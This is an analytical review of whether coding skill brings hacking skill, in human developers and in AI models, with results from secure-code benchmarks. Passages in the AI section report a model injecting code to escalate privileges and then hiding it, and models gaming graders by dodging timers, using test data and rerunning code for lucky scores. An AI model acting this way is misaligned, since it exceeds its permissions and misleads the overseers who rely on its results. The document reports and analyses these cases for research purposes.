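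However, a 2019 study of working professionals found no statistically significant correlation between technical knowledge and superiors' ratings. The Swedish review describes the study, by Dreibelbis, which compared 12 measures with ratings of 139 people in various cybersecurity jobs. Conscientiousness (0.30), an interest in learning (0.32), problem-solving (0.29) and error detection (0.23) all correlated significantly with the ratings. Since the correlation for technical knowledge was not significant in a sample of 139, it was probably below about 0.17.

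Technical knowledge may still be useful in security despite this result. Employers had presumably screened these people for it, which narrows the range of knowledge among them, just as the military entrance tests do. Selection can even hide a real benefit completely. If a company hires applicants who are excellent at either programming or networks, the weak programmers on its staff will mostly be network experts, and programming skill will appear to make no difference to how well the staff perform.

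Even a strong correlation between programming and later success would not show what programming contributed. The Cyber Test's designers saw it more as an indirect measure of interest and motivation than as a measure of what recruits can already do. They were following military psychologists who found during the Second World War that quizzes on technical subjects measured interest and motivation well. A recruit who knows how an engine works has probably spent weekends repairing one because he enjoys it, so he will probably put more effort into a mechanics course.

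Programming could predict success in security for the same reason. Someone who taught herself to write games at fourteen may do well on a hacking course because computers fascinate her, whether or not her programming skill helps. An employer who only wants to choose good trainees can ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal to one who plans to send all recruits on a programming course first, because the course would raise their programming skill without necessarily making them more interested in computers.

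Selecting for existing knowledge also leaves out people who never had the chance to acquire it. In the Maryland survey, the top quarter on cybersecurity knowledge was less diverse than the top quarter on ability. Canali and colleagues write that knowledge tests can miss applicants with high potential but little exposure to technology. However, they suggest that the Cyber Test disadvantages minority applicants less than most of the standard tests do. Among 50,000 applicants, the gap between white and Black applicants was smaller on the Cyber Test than on the general score (0.55 against 0.81 standard deviations), but the gap between men and women was larger (0.44 against 0.30).

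### Where security workers come from

Workforce surveys by bodies such as ISC2, which certifies security professionals, can in principle show how many of them used to be developers, but that number is very weak evidence of whether programming skill transfers to hacking.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a quarter of the people who enter security come from software development and three-quarters from network administration. This could happen if 400 developers and 1,200 network administrators applied and employers accepted one in four from each group. The difference in numbers would then reflect only who applied. If employers accepted developers at a higher rate, that would show that employers believe programming helps, though they might never have checked. And if developers did better once hired, the reason might be that only those with a strong interest in security had left a well-paid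 job to work in it.

Job categories can also mislead. CATA's designers took their example job titles from the US government's NICE framework, which sorts cybersecurity jobs by function and includes development jobs alongside attacking and defending ones. A programmer who moves into one of those development jobs counts as a security worker but may go on writing software and never hack, so the move is not evidence that programming leads to hacking ability. Similarly, a framework that lists programming as a requirement for a role records what experts think the role needs, but does not test whether people without that skill fail.

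People who stay in security jobs may also differ from those who leave. The Swedish review cites a 2020 study by Strang, which found that military cybersecurity personnel were more suspicious than other personnel, and that the difference was greater among those with more years in security roles. The work may teach people to be suspicious, which would support the view that practice can develop a security mindset, or trusting people may find the work unpleasant and leave.

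An employer can avoid most of these problems by testing applicants on the task itself. In Schmidt and Hunter's large review of hiring methods, which the Swedish paper summarises, work-sample tests had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54, compared with 0.51 for general cognitive ability. An employer hiring a vulnerability finder or code reviewer could ask applicants to find the flaws in a program whose flaws it already knows. A developer who could not find them would do badly on this test, even with an impressive career in software.

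### What developers say about secure coding

Companies that train their existing developers are more interested in secure coding than in hacking. Many have written secure-coding guidelines, such as always sending user input separately from an SQL query. Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, surveyed 194 industrial developers about these guidelines over seven months in 2020. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents gave an average of 2.57 to the statement that their company checks whether projects follow the guidelines, and 2.42 to the statement that it has a well-established process for developing secure software. They were more confident that they knew the harm an exploited vulnerability in their products could do (3.87).

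When asked why they did not use guidelines, developers said they did not know enough about them, relied on automatic tools, had never had a security problem, or lacked support from managers. These answers are consistent with the password experiments.

An earlier pilot of the same survey, reported in *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), had more favourable results. Of 59 developers in China, Turkey and Germany, 60 per cent agreed that they had the skills to write secure code, and 54 per cent that they had the knowledge. Eighty-six per cent agreed that following guidelines was an important part of developing their products, but only 48 per cent knew that their company had a policy requiring it. In the larger survey, the average rating for the importance of guidelines in product development was 2.36, which is on the side of disagreement.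 The pilot's respondents came from only three companies and were attending three-day workshops on secure coding, which probably made them more aware of the right answer.

Neither survey measured how well respondents write code, because they only described themselves. Most of the freelancers who stored passwords with a reversible encoding would presumably have said that they had the necessary skills too. Both papers also repeat a claim that fewer than half of developers can spot vulnerabilities. That claim comes from a GitLab survey of more than 4,000 developers, and a questionnaire is weak evidence of ability. Gasiba and colleagues say that their aim was to motivate training, and they develop training games themselves. That is no reason to dismiss their data, which they published for others to check, but the surveys are much better evidence that developers need training than that training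 works.

### Whether training works

Gasiba and colleagues propose capture-the-flag events to teach developers secure coding, and Waage and Morris want the Army to include one in a five-day selection course. There is a good argument for these events, because players quickly learn whether an attack works and ordinary programming rarely gives that feedback, but their use still needs a controlled test.

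The training studies described so far had mixed results. Students with security training rated flaws more accurately, and lessons in game theory improved strategic reasoning, but the online courses made no detectable difference in the contests. None of these studies retested the same people months later, so they cannot show how long any gains lasted.

A single company workshop is too small to settle the matter. The largest of the three in the survey pilot had 30 developers. If the organisers had randomly assigned half of them to a capture-the-flag event and half to an ordinary lecture, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, they would have to run the same experiment at perhaps ten companies.

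### How quickly people reach a given level

None of the studies described here measures how long a developer or, say, a network administrator takes to become useful, which is what an employer choosing between them would most like to know. The military courses come closest, because everyone on them has the same amount of time and the final grade partly reflects how fast people learned. But the grade also reflects what they knew on the first day.

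A simple model shows why it matters which of these explains a good grade. Suppose that a trainee's skill after *t* weeks is

skill = *s* + *g* · *t*,

where *s* is the starting level and *g* the gain per week. In one case, a programmer starts at 30 points, a network administrator starts at 10, and both gain 2 points a week. In another, both start at 10, but the programmer gains 3 points a week and the administrator 2. After a 20-week course, the programmer has 70 points and the administrator 50 in either case. Twenty weeks later, the programmer's lead is still 20 points in the first case but has grown to 40 in the second. A single test at the end of the course cannot tell the two cases apart.

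Researchers would need to test both groups at the start and several times afterwards. The Swedish study did part of this by giving its conscripts the selection test again before they graduated. Their two scores had a correlation of 0.60. If everyone had gained the same amount, measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation from 1 to about 0.8, because the test's reliability, judged by how consistently people answered its different questions, was about 0.8. The further drop to 0.60 suggests that some conscripts gained more from the year than others and changed places in the ranking. With 27 people, however, chance could account for much of that further drop, and the correlation cannot show whether the conscripts who gained most were the ones who could already program.

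## The argument from human developers to AI systems

The military studies show how people learn a cyber job when they are taught it. AI forecasters often ask whether a language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text and code, will be able to hack if a company trains it to write software but doesn't teach it to attack systems. Two arguments based on the evidence from human developers lead to opposite answers. They make mostly the same claims about people but differ on which human limitations a model shares.

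### Three meanings of "automatically"

Someone who says that hacking ability will come "automatically" with coding ability may be making any of three claims:

- The untrained claim is that a model can hack although its makers never set it security tasks in training, such as breaking into a practice server. It may have read a great deal about security.
- The unexposed claim is that a model can hack although its training data held no security material at all, so no vulnerability reports, published exploits or lectures on SQL injection.
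- The unprompted claim is that a model will hack although nobody using it has mentioned security.

The claim that a model can hack without exposure to security material is much stronger than the claim that it can hack without training on security tasks, because those tasks are themselves security material. The claim that a model hacks unprompted is about its behavior rather than its ability. A model that spent months attacking practice servers might still not attack anything unless someone asked it to.

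In nearly all published claims, the model gained its hacking ability without being trained to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, at first released only to selected partners. They write that they did not explicitly train it to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic gives much the same explanation for a later model, Claude Opus 5, in its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks). *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, had already made the claim about an imaginary model, whose training in coding and web browsing would also "make it a good hacker".

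Some models cannot be used to test whether programming skill brings hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported that the abilities that make OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex good at writing code also raise security concerns. But OpenAI had trained that model to identify vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia, so its hacking ability may come as much from that training as from its coding skill. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying of the previous version that general improvements "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity".

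The unexposed claim, that a model could learn to hack from programming knowledge alone, is hard to test. A researcher would have to remove every vulnerability report from the training data, then decide whether to remove code comments that warn against pasting user input into a query and bug fixes whose descriptions mention an attacker. Even without comments, many safely written queries would teach the model something about writing queries safely. If a model trained this way worked out from the rules of SQL alone that a quotation mark could let a stranger log in, that would be strong evidence that programming knowledge is enough.

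Most reports of successful hacking concern models that somebody told to attack, rather than models that hacked unprompted. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major operating system "when directed by a user to do so". The UK government's AI Security Institute also says it explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access.

*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, by the machine-learning researcher uberdavid, collects examples from the Mythos Preview system card in which the model broke rules during ordinary tasks. In one, it injected code into a configuration file to gain higher privileges and made the code disable itself afterwards. Nobody had asked for an exploit, but it was a shortcut. Apparently, a model can sometimes exploit a system without being told to when that helps it finish a task, though this doesn't show that models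 attack systems for no reason.

Different human experiments are relevant to different claims. The finding that some developers store passwords in plain text until the client objects is evidence only about unprompted behaviour. The closest human counterparts for the untrained claim are developers who have had no security training but know they should look for flaws. The unexposed claim has almost no human counterpart, because nearly all working web developers have heard of SQL injection.

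### Why hacking might not come free

The pessimistic argument about transfer, which is the reassuring one about AI, has three premises:

1. People who are good at building software often lack security skill.
2. They lack it because security is a different skill, and not because they have had no time or reason to apply the skill they have.
3. A model's coding ability resembles a developer's in the respects that matter here.

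On this argument, a model that gets better at coding will not become good at hacking unless somebody trains it to hack. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several writers defend parts of it or reach a similar conclusion for other reasons, but no published source sets it out in full as an argument from human developers.

There is good evidence for the premise that builders often lack security skill, but it comes mostly from students, freelancers and ordinary professionals. A frontier model may be closer to the world's best programmers, hardly any of whom took part in the experiments. Programmers who write operating systems, for example, may already know much of what an exploit depends on. The contests lend the premise some support, since they included strong teams and still showed only a weak link between building and breaking, but they did not compare strong builders with mediocre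 ones.

The claim that security is a different skill is the easiest to challenge. The password experiments show that some of the gap comes from developers not attending to security, and even the prompted reviewers, who missed about half the flaws, may have lacked time as much as skill. Careers also contribute to the gap. Working hours are limited and employers pay most developers to deliver features, so few developers ever practise attacking software.

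A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that an hour of programming teaches as much about hacking as τ hours of security practice, where τ is between 0 and 1. Someone who has spent *p* hours programming and *s* hours on security then has a hacking skill of *s* + τ*p*. If everybody has the same total of *H* hours, so that *s* = *H* − *p*, then

hacking skill = (*H* − *p*) + τ*p* = *H* − (1 − τ)*p*.

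Among people with the same total hours, those who have programmed more are worse at hacking for every value of τ below 1, although every hour of programming helped them. With τ = 0.4 and 10,000 total hours, a developer who spent 9,000 of them programming has a hacking skill of 4,600, and a hacker who spent 3,000 programming has 8,200. Programming supplied 3,600 of the developer's 4,600, but an observer who compared the two might conclude that it is useless for hacking.

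Unlike a human developer, a model does not have to choose between programming and security as an occupation. A company has a limited computing budget, but it can add coding tasks to a model's training without removing text about security. If τ is positive, the model's hacking ability rises with its coding ability, and no loss of security training offsets the gain.

This explains differences between occupations much better than it explains the experiments on experience. Most developers in the blindspot experiments had presumably spent little time on security, so the model predicts that those with more programming experience should have done better by τ for each extra hour of it. The experiments found no detectable difference, so either τ is small for that kind of task or the experiments could not reveal it.

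The analogy also assumes that a model's coding ability resembles a developer's. One reason to doubt this is that companies now train models as coding agents, which work through large unfamiliar projects, run the software, read the errors and try again. Professional vulnerability finders work in much the same way. The human experiments mostly measured experience by years in the job, but a developer who has spent ten years on one payroll program may have had less practice at navigating unfamiliar code than such a model.

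But there are reasons to expect models to resemble human developers in the ways that do the most damage. Models learn to write code largely from code that people wrote, including its vulnerabilities. Training then rewards them for code that passes tests, and tests rarely include hostile inputs unless their author was thinking about security. Human developers make mistakes with functions like `input` for the same reason. A model could write many working programs and learn little from them about how an attacker would misuse one.

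### Why hacking might come cheaply

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which Thomas and Erin Ptacek posted in March 2026. Thomas Ptacek found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, and jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, calls him a long-respected vulnerability researcher. He does not argue from experiments on developers, but his case fits the human evidence well when written out as premises:

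1. Finding vulnerabilities takes an understanding of code, exposure to many kinds of flaw, and sustained attention.
2. A model gets the understanding from learning to code.
3. It gets the exposure from reading.
4. It gets the attention from an instruction.

If programming skill brings hacking skill, a model that codes well could hack when given little more than a request. The blogger Willison (2026) sums up Ptacek's reasons as knowledge already in the model, pattern matching and brute force.

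Ptacek describes discovery as matching code against known kinds of flaw, then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the flawed line and do damage there. For the login function, the first step is noticing that the code pastes text into a query, and the second is tracing that text back to a form anyone can fill in. Good programmers already trace input through a program when they hunt ordinary bugs.

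This description omits the choice of what to attack. *AI vulnerability research*, the security company Snyk's guide to research with AI, calls coming up with a project the biggest advantage human researchers have left. In *You are the Blackboard*, Traxler (2025) describes a hunt that used AI agents to narrow millions of lines of code down to three flawed lines. She says that bug bounty hunters often consider target selection their most important skill, and she credits years of security experience with helping her reject the agents' false alarms.

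Ptacek's answer is that successful attackers will stop choosing and aim at everything. The earlier formula for choosing targets shows why this might work. To break even on a find worth $5,000, an expert who charges $100 an hour and needs 40 hours has to be at least 80 per cent sure of succeeding. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000 in all, or less than $20 a run. At that price, a 0.4 per cent chance of success is enough. (A run is not as thorough as a week of an expert's time, so the two chances are not chances of the same thing.)

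AI also changes which software is at risk, because it makes skilled attention less scarce. Ptacek argues that many programs have been safe because skilled people did not bother to attack them. Hackers put up with learning how font software arranges its data in memory because that helped them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. Few made the same effort for routers or printers, but a model's effort does not depend on a target's prestige.

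The premise that models get their exposure from reading has strong support, because security people publish so much. Reading published reports was one of the main ways hackers had learned about more kinds of vulnerability than testers, and a model can read all of them. Ptacek's example is a flaw in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Rails accepted data in a format called YAML, the code that read YAML would create any kind of object the sender named, and creating certain objects ran code that an attacker could exploit. Each of these facts looked unremarkable, but together they let strangers take over websites. Ptacek thinks that a model trained on the source code of web frameworks has already learned all this, and that someone only has to ask for it.

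The Rails example is weaker evidence than it seems because the flaw became famous a dozen years ago, and a model that explains it today may be repeating an article about it. The argument requires that a model can use its reading to combine facts that nobody had yet combined in print, and explaining an old flaw doesn't show that it can. This is partly why Carlini and colleagues focus on undiscovered vulnerabilities, which a model cannot have read about.

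Another objection is that the best techniques are not in print. One researcher Ptacek consulted, whom he calls the smartest he knows, expects AI agents to produce working exploits for practically everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. It is unclear whether agents will rediscover the many techniques that were never written down. Ptacek himself learned in the 1990s by crowding around terminals at conferences with other people who were working out the first exploits of their kind.

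The field's history suggests that such secrets do not last. Root Evidence, a security company, recounts that attacks such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection began as the "tribal knowledge" of a few specialists, were then taught in papers and courses, and eventually became routine. If that pattern continues, models will lag behind the best human hackers for as long as specialists keep their techniques secret. Ptacek adds that most exploit development is not new science, and that his own most damaging finds tended to be boring.

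Some knowledge is missing from reports because it is hard to put into words, not because anyone is keeping it secret. A published report describes how the finder reached the flaw, but usually leaves out the failed attempts and what made the finder give up on each. Reading many reports therefore teaches much more about vulnerabilities than about how to search for them. An agent may be able to learn how to search through practice.

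The human evidence is a problem for the last premise, that an instruction supplies the attention. Asking freelancers to store passwords securely made most of them try, but did not make their attempts much better. Ptacek would presumably reply that the freelancers lacked knowledge that a model has. Carlini and colleagues provide some support for this. They report that Anthropic engineers asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The engineers had no formal security training, and the skill came from the model. Carlini and colleagues do not report how often such requests failed.

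An instruction is also easy to repeat. If a single run has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand independent runs have a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic does this. A short script gives the model the same request repeatedly, each time with a different source file as the starting point, and then gives each report to a fresh run that checks whether the flaw is real. Varying the file keeps the runs from all searching in the same way. Repetition helps only if a single run has some chance of finding the flaw.

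### What practice adds

Neither argument includes a separate premise about practice, even though the students in the reverse-engineering experiment had all taken a course and still needed far longer than the experts. Hacking gives unusually clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. If a model needs practice to become good at hacking, it matters whether training in coding provides any.

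*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (beren, 2026) makes the best case that security training produced Mythos Preview's hacking skill, though beren, an AI researcher, labels the post highly speculative and claims no inside information. beren suspects reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Attacks suit this method almost perfectly, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and success is much easier to check than to achieve. beren also notes that Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things, and says that a spike in one ability usually comes from training aimed at it.

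This contradicts Anthropic's account. The post says that nobody has explicitly stated where the new ability comes from, but Carlini and colleagues had done so four days earlier. They are in a position to know, though "explicitly" is open to interpretation. For instance, training tasks that ask a model to repair reported bugs could include vulnerabilities, and a company might reasonably not call that security training.

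An uneven pattern of gains is also weak evidence of special training, because steady progress on individual steps can produce a sudden jump in working exploits. An exploit that takes ten steps works only if every step does. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes about 3 per cent of its attempts (0.7¹⁰). If better general training raises the rate per step to 95 per cent, an improvement of about a third, the model completes about 60 per cent of its attempts, a twenty-fold increase. Real agents can retry a failed step, which makes the jump less extreme.

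Coding skill is important even in beren's explanation, because it gets the model started. A model learns nothing from a task at which it never succeeds. If it begins with a one in a million chance of success, 10,000 attempts give it only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding even once. If its coding skill raises the starting chance to one in a thousand, it will almost certainly have several successes to learn from. In the earlier model of trainees, coding skill may affect the weekly gain *g* more than the starting level *s*. The untrained claim would then be false, but a company with a good coding model would need only a short training run to produce a good hacker. In the same post, beren expects freely available models to reach a similar level within a year, because the training does not need a giant model.

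The essay by uberdavid suggests how ordinary coding practice could teach a model to attack systems. The programs that grade a model's work have flaws, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for exploiting them. In one task from the system card, the grader timed how long a function took to run, and the model moved the slow part of the calculation into another function that the grader did not time. In another, the model found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting program on them. Both times, the model identified an assumption the designers had made and violated it, which is close to what practitioners mean by the security mindset.

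If this is right, it answers the objection that coding tasks give no feedback about misuse, because a model in training gains by fooling sloppy tests, while a developer does not. However, the essay is described in its own text as informed speculation, and not all the examples fit. In a third case, the model reran identical code, with labels such as "finalgrind", to try to get a lucky measurement. That is cheating, but it takes no insight into how a system works. The examples also show that the model could exploit graders, but not that doing so taught it to hack. Skill at analysing code may have produced both abilities.

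The essay also appeals to research in which training a model on a narrow behaviour changed it broadly. For example, a model taught to use old-fashioned names for birds went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. By analogy, a model rewarded for breaking assumptions might take on a character that breaks them everywhere. Such wide transfer would be very unlike the human pattern, in which training in chess or memory did not carry over to other skills. But these results concern a model's dispositions rather than its abilities. A model that acts like a hacker may look for flaws more readily, which would matter for the claim about unprompted behaviour, without being any better at exploiting them.

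Claude Opus 5 is the most useful case for separating the effect of reading from that of practice. In the announcement quoted by Willison, Anthropic says that it deliberately kept security tasks out of the model's training, and that the model came close to the more powerful Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was well behind at exploiting them. We would expect this result if coding and reading were enough for finding vulnerabilities but exploiting them took practice. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that model size matters too, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap.

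### Coding skill and benchmark scores

Both arguments treat coding ability as the same quantity in people and machines. The human studies measured it by years of programming, a quiz score, a job title, or whether someone had finished a program that passed its tests. Researchers usually measure it in a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems given to every model.

A benchmark score can rise without any gain in skill. In a Hacker News thread, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a commenter quotes OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real bugs from open-source projects. Because many companies train their models on those projects, the models had seen some of the answers and could reproduce fixes that people had written. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model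 had seen in training. A rule like "better coders are slightly better at security" is about coding skill, so a forecaster could not apply it directly to such a score.

Years of experience are a poor measure of programming skill, so the human studies may understate how much that skill helps with hacking. Benchmarks may overstate how much skill a model has gained.

Even with perfect measures, the experiments would still have compared different people at one moment, whereas a forecaster wants to know what happens as one line of models improves. Height and vocabulary are almost unrelated among adults of the same age, but they rise together as a child grows because both depend on age. Coding and hacking ability could likewise be almost unrelated across developers but rise together across models, because more computing power and better training improve both.

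A correlation between coding and hacking skill would be enough for prediction. Someone who sees a child grow by 20 centimetres can safely guess that the child has learned new words, and someone who sees a model's coding improve could guess that its hacking has improved, whether or not one causes the other. A company that wants to sell a model that codes well but cannot hack needs more than a correlation, because it has to know whether it can train one ability without the other.

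In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the security abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was more capable overall than its predecessor but about the same at security. This suggests that general and security abilities can be separated to some degree. But outsiders would need a version trained without those measures to tell how much the security abilities would otherwise have risen.

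### A developer who has read every report

A thought experiment about a hypothetical developer helps sort the human findings that should carry over to a model from those that should not. She is experienced, but she has no special talent for security and has never attacked anything herself. She has read and remembers every public vulnerability report, she never gets tired or bored, and somebody has asked her to look for flaws in a program.

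| Finding about human developers | Does it apply to her? |
|---|---|
| Without a prompt, most do not think about security | No, somebody has asked her |
| Many treat security as extra work that should cost more | No, her time is free |
| Testers know fewer kinds of flaw than hackers do | No, she knows every published kind |
| Many believe that weak methods such as MD5 are safe | Probably not, after so many reports of stolen passwords |
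| Prompted reviewers still miss about half the flaws | Partly |
| People fail to use what they know in a new setting | Partly |
| Novices read assembly language far more slowly than experts | Yes, but she can afford to be slow |
| Exploit builders learn by trial and error | Yes |

Most of the problems in the password experiments would not arise with her. The holiday program is a better test. She has probably read about an online shop that accepted an order for a negative number of items and paid the customer. To find the flaw in the holiday program, she has to see that buying minus five days of holiday is the same trick. The children who could do the arithmetic but could not solve a market problem show that people do not always make such connections. But the children had one attempt, and she can compare the program with every report she remembers.

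For a short program, that kind of persistence might be enough. If she knew a thousand kinds of flaw and checked every line for each of them, at ten seconds a check, the 160 lines that the reviewers saw in the experiment on instructions and checklists would take her about 19 days without sleep. She would do this, though no human reviewer would. The medical records system that the students tested has almost four million lines and would take her more than 1,200 years. Both estimates assume that every flaw sits on a single line, which the Rails flaw did not. For large programs, she therefore needs the professional finders' sense of which parts deserve attention, and she has not practised choosing them.

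A company could employ 1,200 copies of her and finish in a year, or let one copy rank the files and start with the riskiest, as Carlini and colleagues do with Mythos Preview. It could also let her practise on servers that tell her when an attack works. She would then get better at judging where to look and at building exploits, but she would no longer be an example of the claim that a skilled programmer can hack without training. Those who expect hacking to need little training think her reading and patience can replace most of that practice, and those who expect it to need more disagree.

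Copies of her would share blind spots more completely than any team of human reviewers would. A kind of flaw that one copy cannot recognise would get past all 1,200, even if each copy reviewed a different file.

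## AI coding and hacking ability compared with the human pattern

If AI models resemble human developers in the relevant ways, they should write programs that work but are insecure. Telling them to pay attention to security should help only partly, and they should be poor hackers until someone trains them to hack. Results from 2025 and 2026 support the prediction about insecure code, but they support the prediction about instructions only for some tasks. The prediction about hacking looks wrong at first sight, but it is also the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing how companies trained their models, which they describe only briefly.

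### Programs that work and programs that are safe

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests from strangers. The models had to write 28 applications, such as a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers checked whether each program worked, then ran attacks that security specialists had prepared. A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, so the results can only overstate how secure the programs were.

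OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for 60 per cent of the tasks, the highest share of the eleven models. Attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 35 per cent.

In the calculator, for example, the shortest way to work out a sum that a visitor has typed is to run the text as code, the danger that many developers missed in Python's old `input` function. Safe versions of the calculator were about 15 per cent longer than unsafe ones. Across all the applications the difference was only about 6 per cent, so the extra length can't have kept the models from writing safe code.

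These models date from early 2025, and the tasks were small programs written from scratch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on large existing projects. They used open-source Python projects in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. For each task, they deleted the feature that had contained the vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. The project's ordinary tests showed whether the new feature worked, and the tests added with the fix showed whether the flaw was back. The benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code.

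Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, working through an agent called SWE-agent, wrote a working feature in 57 per cent of the tasks and a working and secure one in 11.8 per cent. About four in five of its working features had a vulnerability. In one case, the agent rewrote a password check so that it answered faster in certain situations, and an outsider could learn from the timing which usernames existed.

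SusVibes measures how often a model avoids security mistakes in features where a person has already made one. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original human code passed the ordinary tests and failed the security tests, so the people who first wrote these features would score 100 per cent for working code and zero for secure code. The SusVibes results therefore do not show that four-fifths of all AI-written code is vulnerable, or that the agent was worse than a human programmer.

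### What the newest models score

Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes. It sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that AI-written code is insecure, but it publishes a lot of detail about its scoring. The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) and Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the third divided by the second.

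| Model (coding agent) | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (SWE-agent) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Cursor) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 (Cursor) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
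| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

More than half of the working code from the newest models still has the vulnerability the tests check for, so the human pattern holds. But the share of working code that is secure has tripled since Claude Sonnet 4, which would be unexpected if better coding had no effect on security. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote working code equally often, but GPT-5.5's working code was secure about twice as often, so a model's coding score doesn't determine how secure its code will be.

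Small differences in the table mean little. Endor Labs has 200 tasks but excludes some from its scores because their security tests are unfairly strict, and its percentages are consistent with a total of 179. With that many tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on a score like Fable 5.1's is about seven points either way. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports a score of 37.4 per cent for the same model, which is one more task out of 179 than in the table.

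Memorisation is a bigger problem. The repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for signs that an agent recalled a repair or found it in the project's history, and counts those solutions as failures. This lowers Opus 5's score from 46.4 to 32.4 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 41.3 to 37.4 per cent. The higher figure for Opus 5 overstates its ability because it includes those solutions, and the lower one understates it if the model could have solved any of those tasks unaided.

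Another benchmark gave similar results. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best of six frontier agents wrote working and secure code in 25.1 per cent of 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The benchmark appears to be *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four Chinese models. It counts secure code only if the code also works, because an agent that writes nothing passes every security test.

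The same review suggests that the weakness may not be specific to security. On 498 tasks that involved making existing software faster, agents averaged less than a quarter of the speed-up that human experts had achieved. Ordinary tests rarely check speed or security.

### Asking for secure code

Telling human developers to write secure code made a large difference if they had not thought about security, and a small one if they did not know how to write secure code. Experiments on models show much the same split, although its size varies between experiments.

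Vero and colleagues gave models one of three requests: a plain one, one with a general reminder to follow good security practice, and one that named every danger in the application. The general reminder considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but made no significant difference to the others. In some applications, including the forum, models that had mostly written insecure programs wrote almost only secure ones when given the reminder. Vero and colleagues conclude that in those cases the models could write a secure program but ignored security unless asked.

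Requests that named the dangers produced the highest share of secure programs, but fewer of the programs worked. A client could rarely write such a request, because only a security specialist would know all the dangers beforehand.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reused the reminder with three newer models, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all three also wrote substantially more secure back ends. The prediction that a reminder helps only a little seems out of date for small programs with well-known solutions.

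Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a security instruction lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent across five older models, including GPT-4o. With 50 requests per model, the difference was ten programs out of 250, and one model did slightly worse with the instruction. The instruction had almost no effect on memory allocation errors. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) found that an instruction reduced the vulnerability rate much more, by 37 per cent for a small model and 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. It was least reliable when the user had asked for a feature that conflicted with safe practice, and in those cases it sometimes made the code worse.

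Some of this disagreement must come from the models and some from how each experiment counts vulnerabilities. *SecureForge* (2026) compared a casual request, a request for secure production code, and a request that also described the weakness under test. All three reduced weaknesses less than the paper's own method, which searches automatically for better instructions. The comparison is not neutral, because the researchers were testing their own method against simple alternatives.

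SusVibes is the best evidence that a reminder can leave most of the problem in place, because Zhao and colleagues included one in their basic set-up, which produced the 11.8 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. They then tried two stronger forms of help. In one, the agent first picked the likely kinds of weakness from a list. In the other, the researchers told it which kind the task involved.

| Help given | Tasks with a working feature (of 186) | Tasks with a working and secure feature |
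|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 93 | 27 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 |

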